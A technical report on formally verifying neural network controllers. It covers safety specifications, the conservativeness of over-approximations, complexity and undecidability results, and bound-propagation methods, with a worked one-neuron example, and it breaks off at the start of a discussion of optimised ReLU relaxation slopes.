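# The cost and conservativeness of formally verifying neural network controllers in uncertain environments

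## What is verified and what a proof claims

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as how hard to brake or how far to tilt a rotor. Engineers have long written controllers as explicit formulas, but increasingly they train neural networks for the job, either by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) or by imitating an existing controller. These networks often work well, but nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in a situation that never came up in training. Formal verification aims to prove that the machine, when controlled by the network, stays out of danger from every starting point in a stated set and under every disturbance in a stated range.

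Such proofs take a great deal of computation. The methods that make them feasible reason about a larger set of behaviours than the machine really has. If that set contains a crash that the machine cannot have, the proof fails although the controller is safe. This excess is called conservativeness. Gusts, sensor errors and other drivers increase both the computation and the conservativeness, because the proof has to cover them too.

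### A car behind a braking car

Adaptive cruise control is a standard test case. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Two cars drive in one lane, and a network of five layers with 20 neurons each controls the rear car, called the ego car. Every 0.1 seconds the network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration command. Then the lead car suddenly brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s².

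The network is the controller. The plant is the physical system under control, here the two cars, and is described by equations of motion. Its state is the position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car, six numbers in all. Each car's acceleration changes at the rate −2a + 2c − 0.0001v², where c is the command and the last term is air drag, so a command takes effect with a lag of about half a second. The controller and the plant, each acting on the other over time, form the closed loop.

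The initial set is the set of starting states the proof is meant to cover. In this benchmark, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, the ego car starts between 10 and 11 m at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and neither is accelerating. The horizon, the time the proof covers, is 5 seconds, or 50 control decisions. The safety specification requires the distance between the cars to be at least 10 m plus the distance the ego car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. At 30.2 m/s, that is about 52 m. The cars start at least 79 m apart, so the ego car begins with at least about 27 m to spare.

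What a proof shows for this benchmark depends heavily on the time horizon. If the ego car ignored the braking and held 30.2 m/s, the gap would shrink by about 12 m in five seconds, and the specification would still hold. It would fail between the sixth and seventh seconds. A valid five-second proof could therefore be obtained for a controller that never brakes.

The initial set matters just as much. *NNV* (2020), which introduced an earlier verification tool, analyzes a similar cruise controller for two ranges of the lead car's starting speed, 29 to 30 m/s and 24 to 25 m/s. In the slower case, the ego car violates the safe distance at some control steps. A claim that the controller is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting states.

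The ARCH-COMP car benchmark lacks uncertainty because it fixes the lead car's braking command at −2. A real lead driver may brake harder, or brake and then release, and a real radar misreads distances. The uncertainty set is the range of disturbances, sensor errors or unknown parameters that a proof must cover. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes process noise, which disturbs the plant's state, from measurement noise, which corrupts the controller's input. It assumes known bounds on both and nothing about the probabilities within those bounds. A worst-case proof therefore gives a rare gust the same weight as a common one, provided both lie in the set.

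### The claim with its quantifiers

Write xₜ for the state at step t, π for the controller, f for the plant's equations and wₜ for the disturbance at step t. The closed loop is then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ), wₜ).

Let X₀ be the initial set, W the uncertainty set, n the number of steps in the horizon and Aₜ the set of unsafe states at step t. The safety claim reads:

for every x₀ in X₀, for every w₀, …, wₙ₋₁ in W, and for every t from 0 to n: xₜ is not in Aₜ.

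*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this setup, with one fixed unsafe set. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lets the unsafe set change from step to step, so the set can represent a moving obstacle.

All three quantifiers are "for every", so one start, one sequence of disturbances and one moment at which the system is unsafe are enough to refute the claim. Proving it requires covering infinitely many starts and disturbance sequences at once, which is done by computing with sets. The reachable set Rₜ contains every state the closed loop can be in at step t, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbances. The first set is R₀ = X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ consists of f(x, π(x), w) for all x in Rₜ and all w in W. The claim is then that Rₜ and Aₜ have no state in common at any step up to n.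 If the plant moves in continuous time, it must also be safe between control decisions. For example, a car whose controller acts at 1.0 and 1.1 seconds must also be at a safe distance at 1.05 seconds.

Many specifications add a goal, such as a robot reaching a location. This changes the quantifiers, because for every start there must exist a time at which the system is in the goal set, whatever the disturbances were. Researchers call the combination a reach-avoid property. This report mostly covers the "avoid" half.

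Proving that a controller is safe for all time requires more than extending a finite horizon. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) defines "certified safe" both for a finite number of steps and for all time. The unlimited version applies when, at some step, the computed set of next states lies wholly inside the computed set of current states and no unsafe state has been found so far. From then on, the system can only reach states that the proof has already covered. Another way is to find a condition that stays true once it holds. For cruise control, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses the condition that the gap p is positive and 2Bp ≥ v², where v is the relative speed and B the strongest braking. Since v²/(2B) is the distance needed to bring the relative speed to zero, the condition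 means that emergency braking would still prevent a collision. A controller whose actions never break this condition is safe at every later time.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes the network, the plant and the specification and returns a verdict. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used tool, list three:

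- **Verified**: the verifier has found a proof, and the claim holds for everything in the stated sets.
- **Falsified**: the verifier has found a counterexample, a concrete allowed case that breaks the specification.
- **Unknown**: it has found neither, often because the time budget ran out.

A method is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides the question. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes completeness in terms of optimisation, where a complete verifier computes the exact worst case over the allowed inputs and an incomplete one computes only a bound on it. Researchers are unwilling to give up soundness, and the rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifying networks in isolation, reflect this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP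 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores as 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer.

A sound proof may not hold for the deployed network, because most proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. The two can disagree on cases very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rules in 2026 so that only a counterexample that breaks the specification without any numerical tolerance can overturn another tool's proof.

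The exact reachable set usually takes too much computation to find, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the true one and is usually larger. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the true set. If it does contain unsafe states, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any of them. Everett and colleagues give this as the reason to want tight sets, since a loose one can make verification fail on systems that meet their specification. Kresse and colleagues likewise warn that a controller that fails certification is not necessarily unsafe. For classifiers, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma and Samavi, 2026) uses the term "false negatives" for inputs that a loose verifier fails to certify but a tighter one certifies.

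When a conservative method errs, it errs on the side of caution by withholding a certificate from a safe controller. The correct verdict in that case is "unknown", because "unsafe" requires an actual trajectory that violates the specification. When a random simulation seems to show a violation, the developers of CORA, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, check that run again with set-based analysis, because ordinary simulations have numerical errors.

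Testing errs in the opposite direction, because it can miss real violations. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) call the search for a counterexample falsification, and note that an unsuccessful search guarantees nothing. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) quantifies the risk. If violating cases have probability ε under the distribution from which the tester draws, N independent random tests miss all of them with probability (1 − ε)^N. For a one-in-a-million failure and 100,000 tests, that is about 90 percent. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) shows both kinds of error on one small neural control loop: random sampling of disturbances gave a poor picture of how far the state could stray, while a formal method overestimated the reachable sets so much that it obscured the loop's stability. Akinwande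 and colleagues observe that industry nevertheless relies heavily on sampling because it scales. A test on a real vehicle also checks the vehicle itself, which no proof does, since a proof holds for the equations f and depends on how accurately they describe the vehicle.

### An example small enough to check by hand

The car has six state variables and a network of a hundred neurons, too many for pencil and paper. The following system has one state variable and two neurons, and it will serve throughout:

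x⁺ = x + 0.5·π(x), with π(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

Here x⁺ is the state one step after x, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the most common activation function, the nonlinear step inside a neuron. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

If x is zero or positive, then ReLU(−x) = 0 and ReLU(x) = x, so π(x) = −x. If x is negative, then ReLU(−x) = −x and ReLU(x) = 0, so again π(x) = −x. The network is therefore linear. Substituting −x for π(x) gives x⁺ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so the state halves at each step.

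If the initial set is [−1, 1], there is no disturbance, and the specification is that x never leaves [−1, 1], then the reachable sets are [−0.5, 0.5], [−0.25, 0.25] and so on. The first already lies inside the initial set, so a single exact step proves safety for all time. However, a verifier is not given in advance the fact that π is a straight line. Over [−1, 1], each of the two neurons can receive a positive or a negative input, and the verifier has to cover both cases.

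### How to measure conservativeness

Suppose a verifier encloses the state after one step in [−1.5, 1.5], when the true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. This enclosure is sound but too loose to prove the specification above. Researchers express this looseness in four ways.

The most direct measure of conservativeness is the ratio of the computed set's volume to the true set's, here 3 to 1. Since the true set is rarely known, people compare the computed set with a tighter one or with simulations. Everett and colleagues divide the size of the computed set by that of the smallest box around sampled states and subtract 1, which gives 2 here if the samples include both ends of the true set. Samples tend to miss the extremes, so this figure somewhat overstates the excess. Volume ratios grow quickly with dimension. An enclosure three times as wide as the true set in each of six dimensions has 729 times its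 volume.

Another measure is the number of instances that remain unknown. Suppose four specifications require the absolute value of the state after one step to be at most 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, respectively. The first is false, as the start x = 1 shows. The last follows from the enclosure. The middle two are true, but the enclosure proves neither, so half the instances remain unknown. This measure is close to what a user cares about, but it depends on which instances were chosen, and some of the unknown instances in a realistic benchmark may be unsafe. Ladner and colleagues point out that the right answer for a competition instance is generally not known beforehand.

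Conservativeness can also be measured by the largest initial set for which the proof succeeds. If the enclosure shrinks in proportion to the start interval, a start in [−r, r] yields [−1.5r, 1.5r]. One step can then be proven to stay within [−1, 1] only for r up to 2/3, although r = 1 is actually safe. Reports sometimes mention only in passing that they reduced the initial set. For a benchmark where a cart balances a pole, CORA's proof covers an initial set with each of its four sides cut to 40 percent, which is under 3 percent of the original volume.

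Finally, one can compare the proved bound with the worst case found by a search. In the example, the proof shows that x⁺ is at most 1.5, and trying x = 1 gives 0.5, so the gap is 1. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to assess how loose its bounds are, with a gradient-based search for the worst input. The comparison doesn't require knowing the true worst case, which must lie between the two numbers. A wide gap can therefore come from a loose bound or a weak search, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

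## Why an exact answer is expensive

An exact, or complete, verifier is not conservative. Such verifiers exist for single ReLU networks, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Complexity theory gives good reason to believe that no algorithm can avoid this. When the network runs in a loop with no time limit, no verifier can answer every question correctly, however long the verifier runs.

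### A logic puzzle as a verification question

To show that a problem is hard, theorists usually hide a known hard problem inside it. The usual choice is 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that are either true or false. A formula consists of clauses, and each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause at once. An example with three variables and three clauses is

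(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not p or not q or r).

Setting p to true and the other two variables to false satisfies the formula. A formula with v variables has 2^v possible assignments, and every known method takes exponential time on some formulas.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, turn any such formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes a neuron. For the example the clause neurons are

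- ReLU(1 − p − q − r),
- ReLU(p − q + r − 1),
- ReLU(p + q − r − 1).

When all inputs are 0 or 1, a clause neuron outputs 1 if the assignment makes its clause false and 0 otherwise. For example, the second clause is false only when p = 1, q = 0 and r = 1, and its neuron then outputs 1 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 1.

The inputs can also take values such as 0.5, which stand for neither true nor false. Each variable x therefore gets two more neurons, ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½). Their sum is |x − ½|, which equals ½ at 0 and at 1 and is smaller in between. The output adds these terms and subtracts the clause neurons:

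y = |p − ½| + |q − ½| + |r − ½| − (sum of the three clause neurons).

The output cannot exceed 3/2, and it reaches 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause neuron outputs 0. The satisfying assignment (1, 0, 0) gives 3/2. The assignment (1, 0, 1) violates the second clause and gives 1/2, and the fractional input (½, 1, 1) gives 1. So the safety claim "y stays below 3/2 for all inputs between 0 and 1" is true exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

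In general, a 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, 2v + c hidden neurons and a threshold of v/2. Writing down the network takes little more work than writing down the formula, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The neural network verification competition VNN-COMP uses the same idea to look for bugs in verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists a benchmark named SAT ReLU, whose networks have 2 to 100 inputs. The networks encode logic formulas with known answers, so the organisers know the correct verdicts in advance.

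### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers networks with rational weights and piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, where linear inequalities define the sets of inputs and outputs. The problem is to decide whether some allowed input produces an output in the target set. If the target set is the unsafe set, a "yes" answer means a counterexample exists.

This question is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's length. It is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

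Katz and colleagues announced the theorem in 2017 with gaps in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, they used a counterexample as evidence, but didn't show that one can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. To show that the problem is hard, they encoded 3-SAT with a small subnetwork meant to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but it also accepts everything in between. Katz and colleagues later fixed the second gap. Sälzer and Lange replaced the subnetwork with one built from the |x − ½| terms above.

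*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) addresses the first gap by changing the evidence to a list of which neurons are active, meaning that their input is positive and ReLU passes it on unchanged. Once this list is fixed, every neuron computes a linear function, and the question becomes a linear program, which is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Polynomial-time methods for linear programs have long existed.

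The argument also gives an exact but slow algorithm, which is to try every pattern. The running example has two neurons, ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x), and so four patterns. If only the first neuron is active, x lies in [−1, 0], and if only the second is active, x lies in [0, 1]. In both cases x⁺ = 0.5x. The other two patterns occur only at x = 0. Solving the linear programs for all four patterns gives the exact range [−0.5, 0.5]. With k neurons there are 2^k patterns, so the method is fast when k is small but infeasible for the car controller of the first section, whose 100 neurons allow about 10^30 patterns.

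A verdict of "safe" is harder to back up than a verdict of "unsafe". Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but a proof of safety must rule out violations under every activation pattern. If NP differs from coNP, as most theorists expect, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

### Small networks and rough answers

The problem remains NP-hard even for simple networks. The 3-SAT construction needs only one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also prove NP-hardness for deeper networks whose weights and biases are restricted to zero, one positive number and one negative number, whatever those two numbers are.

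Shrinking the initial set doesn't make exact verification easier in the worst case. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on every input set with an interior, however small. Scaling the input of a ReLU network without biases by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so a hard problem encoded in such a network can be fitted into any neighbourhood of zero. Shifting the inputs moves the problem to a neighbourhood of any other point.

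Roughly estimating the network's largest output is no easier than computing it exactly, as the 3-SAT network shows. Suppose the formula has no solution, and let s be the total distance moved when each coordinate of an input is rounded to the nearer of 0 and 1. The |x − ½| terms at the original input add up to v/2 − s. The rounded input breaks some clause, and because the original input is only s away, that clause's neuron outputs at least 1 − s at the original input. So y is at most v/2 − 1 everywhere.

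Changing the output bias so that the network returns y − (v/2 − 1) makes its maximum 1 if the formula has a solution and at most 0 if it has none. An estimate within any fixed factor of the true maximum would distinguish the two cases and so solve 3-SAT. Upper bounds on the output can be computed quickly, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can keep them within a fixed ratio of the true maximum for every network.

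### Few inputs

The 3-SAT network needs one input per variable, whereas controllers tend to have few inputs. The cruise controller has five, and only three vary if the set speed and time gap stay fixed. With so few inputs, most activation patterns can never occur. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a plane, and 20 planes cut three-dimensional space into at most 1,351 pieces. Each later layer can cut each existing piece into at most 1,351 smaller ones. Five layers produce at most 1,351^5 pieces, or about 4.5 × 10^15, compared with 10^30 activation patterns.

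*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the algorithm that visits every such piece and solves a linear program in it. Let d be the number of inputs, m the number of neurons in the widest layer, and ℓ the number of layers including the output layer. The running time is m^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the length N of the problem. This is polynomial for each fixed d and ℓ, but the exponent of m grows with d. With one hidden layer, doubling its width can multiply the number of pieces by 32 for five inputs and by 1,024 for ten.

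A better kind of algorithm would take time g(d)·N^k, where g may grow arbitrarily fast but the exponent k is the same for every d. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable, and for them a small d keeps the running time manageable even when the network is large. Froese and colleagues show that verification is almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable. For every ℓ ≥ 2, deciding whether an ℓ-layer ReLU network has a positive output anywhere is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension d. Theorists believe that problems hard for any of the classes W[1], W[2] and so on are not fixed-parameter tractable. The classes are ordered by increasing difficulty, and each added layer makes verification hard for at least the next class.

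The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger assumption, under which 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. If it holds, then for any fixed number of layers, two or more, the exponent of N in the running time must grow in proportion to d, and visiting every piece is close to the best possible method. Exact verification is therefore faster for networks with few inputs, but each additional input still raises the power of the network's size in the running time.

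The proof for one hidden layer starts from a graph problem. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, can one pick one node of each colour so that every two of them share an edge? The network has only k inputs, one per colour, however many nodes there are. Each node gets its own whole number, and the numbers are chosen so that all pairwise sums differ, which means a sum identifies the edge. The network produces a narrow spike of height 1 when an input is close to the number of a node of the right colour. For each pair of colours, it produces another spike when the sum of the two inputs is close to the sum for an edge. With three colours there are three node spikes and three edge spikes, so the output can reach 6 if the graph contains the required triple and at most 5 otherwise.

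Depth makes verification hard even when a network has few inputs. Froese and colleagues prove that verifying a network with a single input is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited. This matters for control because a controller that acts many times in a row behaves like a very deep network.

### The loop over a finite horizon

If the plant's equations are linear and the horizon is n steps, one can copy the controller n times, put the plant's update between the copies, and treat the whole chain as one large piecewise linear system. The argument about activation patterns applies unchanged, so safety over a finite horizon is decidable for such plants, and there is still short evidence for any violation. For the car, 50 decisions by a network of 100 neurons make a chain of 5,000 neurons.

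Disturbances enter the problem as additional inputs, so a counterexample consists of a starting state and a disturbance sequence. The problem stays in NP as long as linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, but the number of inputs can rise steeply. The cruise control benchmark has four uncertain starting values. If the lead driver may also choose a new braking command at each of the 50 decisions, the chain has 54 uncertain inputs, and the input dimension appears in the exponent above.

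This short evidence exists because the claim uses only "for every" quantifiers. Some specifications also use "there exists". For example, one might require that, whatever the wind has done so far, some later wind would still let the aircraft land. One sequence of gusts can't refute this, because we would have to show a past wind after which every later wind prevents landing. With such specifications, uncertainty can change the type of problem as well as its size.

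The assumption of a linear plant is restrictive. Air drag grows with the square of speed, which makes the car model nonlinear, and aircraft models usually contain sines and cosines. Exact reachable sets for such plants have no simple description, so verifiers have to enclose the plant's behaviour as well as the network's.

### The loop without a time limit

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that reachability over an unlimited horizon is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly tell, for every controller and plant, whether the closed loop ever reaches the target set. The proof uses a plant that simply takes the network's output as its next state, with a single starting state and no disturbance, so the difficulty comes from neither the physics nor the uncertainty.

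The proof makes the network imitate a two-counter machine. This is a very simple computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters, A and B, that hold whole numbers from zero upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. Simple as these machines are, no program can decide for all of them whether they ever reach the line that says "stop". A small example is:

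- Line 0: add 1 to A.
- Line 1: if B is zero, go to line 0.
- Line 2: stop.

The state of the closed loop consists of the current line L and the two counters. For whole numbers z, the expression ReLU(z + 1) − 2·ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1) equals 1 if z = 0 and 0 otherwise. With z = L this gives a signal s₀ that is 1 on line 0 only, and with z = L − 1 a signal s₁ that is 1 on line 1 only. One step of the machine is then

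A⁺ = A + s₀, B⁺ = B, L⁺ = L + s₀ + s₁ − 2·ReLU(s₁ − B).

Starting from L = A = B = 0, the loop moves to line 1 with A = 1, returns to line 0, moves to line 1 with A = 2, and so on. Schilling and Zimmermann show how to build such a loop for any two-counter machine, using a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Deciding whether the loop reaches the stop line would therefore decide whether the machine halts.

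It is easy to prove that the example never stops. B starts at zero and never changes, so line 1 always jumps back. "B is zero" is a condition that stays true once it holds, like the braking condition for cruise control in the first section. Undecidability means that no method finds such a proof for every safe loop, but many loops have one, and a single exact step was enough for the running example.

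Global asymptotic stability is undecidable too, which answers the possible objection that the counters grow without limit while the speed of a car does not. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) proves this for linear plants with ReLU controllers, x⁺ = Ax + Bψ(x), where A and B are now matrices and ψ is the network. A system is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory converges to zero and trajectories that start close to zero stay close to it.

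The proof is short. Earlier work had established undecidability for saturated linear systems, in which each step multiplies the state by a matrix and then clips every component to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping is something two ReLU neurons can do, because

clip(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1.

For z = 2 this gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, the correct saturated value. A ReLU controller can therefore reproduce any saturated linear system. The state of such a system stays in the box from −1 to 1 after the first step, so the question is undecidable even when the state is bounded. The proof does require arithmetic with unlimited precision. If a simulation stores its state in a fixed number of bits, it must eventually repeat a state, and the question is decidable in principle. But six 64-bit numbers have 2^384 combinations, so this is of little practical use.

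Methods that search for a mathematical certificate of stability can use larger and larger families of candidate functions, but Korda concludes that no computable rule can determine in advance how large a family is sufficient. So when a search fails, the user can't know whether the system is unstable or the family was too small.

Finding a violation is easier than proving that none exists. Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for a class of plants that includes linear plants with several modes, a program can decide exactly whether the loop can reach an unsafe state in 0 steps, then 1 step, then 2, and so on. This search eventually finds a violation if there is one, but it never ends if the loop is safe.

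### From worst cases to trained networks

These theorems imply that, unless P = NP, any sound verifier that finishes in polynomial time on every ReLU network must fail to certify some true safety claims. If it certified all of them, any claim it left uncertified would be false, so it could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Better engineering can reduce this conservativeness but cannot eliminate it while keeping the polynomial-time guarantee.

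The theorems don't identify which networks are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange argue correctly that practical networks easily meet the conditions for hardness, such as having a hidden layer and weights of both signs, but meeting those conditions only puts a network in a class with some hard members. The graph construction relies on spikes a quarter wide at carefully chosen whole numbers, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them.

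Any given network is easy to verify on most small initial sets, although for every small set there is some network that is hard to verify on it. A verifier has to consider two cases only for unstable neurons, those whose input can be positive or negative within the set. If the running example starts in [0.2, 1], neither neuron is unstable, and one linear program gives the exact range [0.1, 0.5]. If it starts in [−r, r], both neurons are unstable no matter how small r is. A controller that steers towards a point where its neurons' inputs change sign will therefore keep producing sets with unstable neurons, even as those sets shrink.

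The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 neurons and so about 10^90 activation patterns, yet Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification runs took between seconds and days, with only some unfinished. The verifier Marabou did worse on some much smaller problems, the SAT ReLU puzzles. In *NeuroCodeBench*, the code repository for that benchmark, emanino reports that in preliminary tests Marabou found solutions instantly when the formula had one, but when it had none, Marabou ran out of time as soon as there were more than two variables. This fits the asymmetry between counterexamples and proofs, but NP-hardness can't explain a failure at three variables, where a person could check all eight assignments by hand, so the cause must lie in how the tool searches.

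The difficulty of verifying a network also depends on how it is written down. Kaulen and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that makes the same claim about a network harder to verify by rewriting the network with more unstable neurons, without changing the function it computes. The running example has the same flaw, since its two ReLU neurons compute a function that needs none.

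## How bounds on a network are computed and why they are loose

Trying every activation pattern takes too long, so most verifiers propagate a whole set of inputs through the network at once. At each layer, they over-approximate the set of possible outputs with a simple shape. This gives lower and upper bounds on each output that hold for every input in the set.

### Intervals

Interval arithmetic keeps one lower and one upper bound per neuron. Suppose a neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ]. The largest z comes from setting xᵢ to uᵢ where the weight wᵢ is positive and to lᵢ where it is negative, and the smallest from the opposite choices. If this gives z the range [l, u], then ReLU(z) has the range [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

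In the running example, with x in [−1, 1], both ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x) lie in [0, 1]. Their difference π(x) therefore lies in [−1, 1], which is its true range. But the computed range of the next state, x + 0.5·π(x), is [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5], the loose enclosure from the first section. To reach 1.5, x and π(x) would both have to be 1, but π(1) = −1.

Interval arithmetic keeps the ranges of the state and the control action but discards the relationship between them. This is a serious loss in a control problem because a good controller acts against the state, and the proof depends on that opposition.

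### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope preserves such links because it represents every quantity as a linear expression in shared unknowns e₁, e₂, and so on, each between −1 and 1. If x = e₁, then −x = −e₁, and the two cancel when added. Zonotopes pass through the linear part of a layer without error.

The error comes only from unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u. For these, the zonotope encloses the bent graph of ReLU in a parallelogram:

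λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

The upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower edge runs parallel to it through the origin. Each unstable neuron adds one unknown for the position between the two edges.

In the running example λ = 1/2, so the analysis replaces ReLU(x) by x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4 and ReLU(−x) by −x/2 + 1/4 + e₃/4. Subtracting the first from the second gives π(x) = −x + (e₃ − e₂)/4, which lies within −x ± 1/2. The next state is then 0.5x + (e₃ − e₂)/8, which lies in [−0.75, 0.75].

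The remaining error arises because the zonotope treats two equal terms as independent. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and ReLU(−x) equals −x/2 + |x|/2. The zonotope keeps the linear parts and encloses each |x|/2 in [0, 1/2]. In the true network the two |x|/2 terms cancel, but the analysis gives each neuron its own unknown, so one term can be 0 while the other is 1/2.

Star sets allow a tighter shape. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a set as a centre plus a combination of basis vectors, whose coefficients may satisfy any list of linear inequalities. For an unstable neuron with output y they use three:

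y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU on [l, u]. The triangle has half the area of the zonotope's parallelogram, and in the running example it gives the exact range for the next state. At x = 1, for instance, the inequalities are satisfied only by ReLU(x) = 1 and ReLU(−x) = 0.

The drawback is that a neuron's range can no longer be computed by adding up coefficients. Finding it requires solving two linear programs, one for each end of the range, and each unstable neuron adds a variable and three inequalities to every later program.

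Tran and colleagues compared these shapes on 17 safety claims about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, all of which their exact method proved true. Zonotopes proved 5 of them in about 0.07 seconds each. A two-inequality relaxation with y ≥ 0 as the only lower bound proved 6, and star sets proved 16, both usually in about 6 seconds per claim. The exact method took 6 seconds to 25 minutes per claim on 90 cores, while the others used one core. These networks have only five inputs, which makes them more like typical controllers than image classifiers are, so the comparison is a good indication of how much the shape matters in control. The 6-second time is a poor measure of the two-inequality method's speed, because the implementation solved linear programs that such a method can avoid.

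### Linear bounds passed backwards

CROWN avoids linear programs by keeping just one line below and one line above each neuron. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced it. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u], the bounds are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the same as before. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can take any value from 0 to 1, because a line with such a slope never rises above ReLU. Setting α = u/(u − l) recovers the zonotope's parallelogram, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

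The computation works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a linear expression in the inputs of those neurons, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the step for every layer leaves a linear function of the network's input. Its maximum over a box is at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one.

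The running example needs only one such step. The next state is

x⁺ = x + 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x).

ReLU(−x) has a positive weight, so its upper line (1 − x)/2 replaces it. ReLU(x) has a negative weight, so its lower line αx replaces it. This gives

x⁺ ≤ x + (1 − x)/4 − αx/2 = 1/4 + (3/4 − α/2)x.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − α/2. By symmetry, the lower bound is −(1 − α/2). So the bounds on the next state are ±1 for α = 0, ±0.75 for α = 1/2, and ±0.5 for α = 1, which is the exact range.

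The lines depend on l and u, the bounds on each neuron's input, so a verifier must compute those bounds first. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest option is to run the same backward computation for each neuron in turn, treating that neuron as the output.

This scheme also works for functions other than ReLU. Zhang and colleagues give bounding lines for the smooth activations tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and Li and colleagues give them for sines and products, which appear in equations of motion. A verifier can therefore pass bounds through the controller and the plant in one computation. Some plant terms add almost no error. For speeds between 30 and 32 m/s, v² in the cruise-control model lies between the lines 62v − 961 and 62v − 960. When multiplied by the drag coefficient of 0.0001, these lines differ by 0.0001 m/s³.

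### Why tools optimise the slope

CROWN and the closely related DeepPoly set the free parameter α by a rule. They choose 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines, so α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 if it is smaller.

On [−1, 1] this rule gives no guidance, because the area is 1 for every α. Yet the slope has a large effect on the result, and the best value depends on what one wants to prove. Three claims about the running example have three different best slopes:

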